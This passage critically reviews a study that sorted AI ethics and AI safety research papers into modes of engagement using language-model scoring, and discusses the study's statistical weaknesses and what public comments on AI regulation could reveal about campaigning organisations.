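Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 research papers published or posted by 9 July 2025. The 1,775 papers on AI ethics are all those from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

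A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 1 and 2 as low to sort the papers into their four modes. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not available.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
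| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 95.4% figure mostly reflects specialisation rather than mutual hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper about facial recognition gets the same low scores if loss of control is irrelevant to its topic. Open attacks were rare, with about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers classed as radical confrontation.

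Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the contents of the 163 papers outside disengagement into 15 themes. Public oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, appeared in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. It also appeared in 7 of the 26 confrontational papers from ethics, so ethics researchers seem to discuss oversight more when criticising the safety field than when looking for common ground.

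The numbers are also small. If bridging papers from both fields were equally likely to mention oversight, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time, according to a standard exact test. But with 15 themes to compare, and assuming the themes are independent, at least one gap that unlikely would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no theme whose share differed significantly between safety and ethics papers overall.

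Openness and security was the only theme whose share differed significantly between the modes of engagement. Many coexistence and bridging papers discussed misuse and the gradual release of models, and some bridging papers also asked who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this theme reflects a key disagreement about how much centralised control is justified. Their interpretation gives some support to the power explanation, which involves the same conflict. But the theme's share differed between ways of engaging with the other field, so this isn't evidence that safety researchers favour control and ethics researchers oppose it.

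The classification has weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by hand for 272 papers, including all those it had first placed in the three rare modes. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, which helped raise the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The final agreement is therefore not fully independent of the model. Nobody checked the 15 themes against a separate human reading.

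Even a perfect classification of the papers would be weak evidence about campaigning organisations, because researchers choose narrow questions and have little reason to discuss every other risk. Campaigners have to respond to the bills legislators introduce, often within weeks. SEIU California and Oakland Privacy can influence a bill without publishing a conference paper, and a researcher whose papers are all classified as disengagement can still sign a joint letter. The collection also ends before SB 53 became law and before the joint letters and declaration of 2026.

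Co-authorship has the same limits, though it suggests how much a few people can matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of links between authors in the same field rose from 83.1% to 89.7%. Cooperation between campaigning organisations may be just as fragile if it depends on a few staff at Encode and similar groups, but nobody has mapped those contacts.

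Public comments to government agencies would be better evidence, because organisations use them to ask for particular rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. But Tran and colleagues put all civil society organisations in one category, so their results don't distinguish a civil rights group from one worried about extinction. They also excluded attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which could remove some of the clearest signs of coordination. If researchers separated the two groups and recorded each instrument requested, they could use the same comments to test all five explanations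 on many more organisations than the Californian lists contain.
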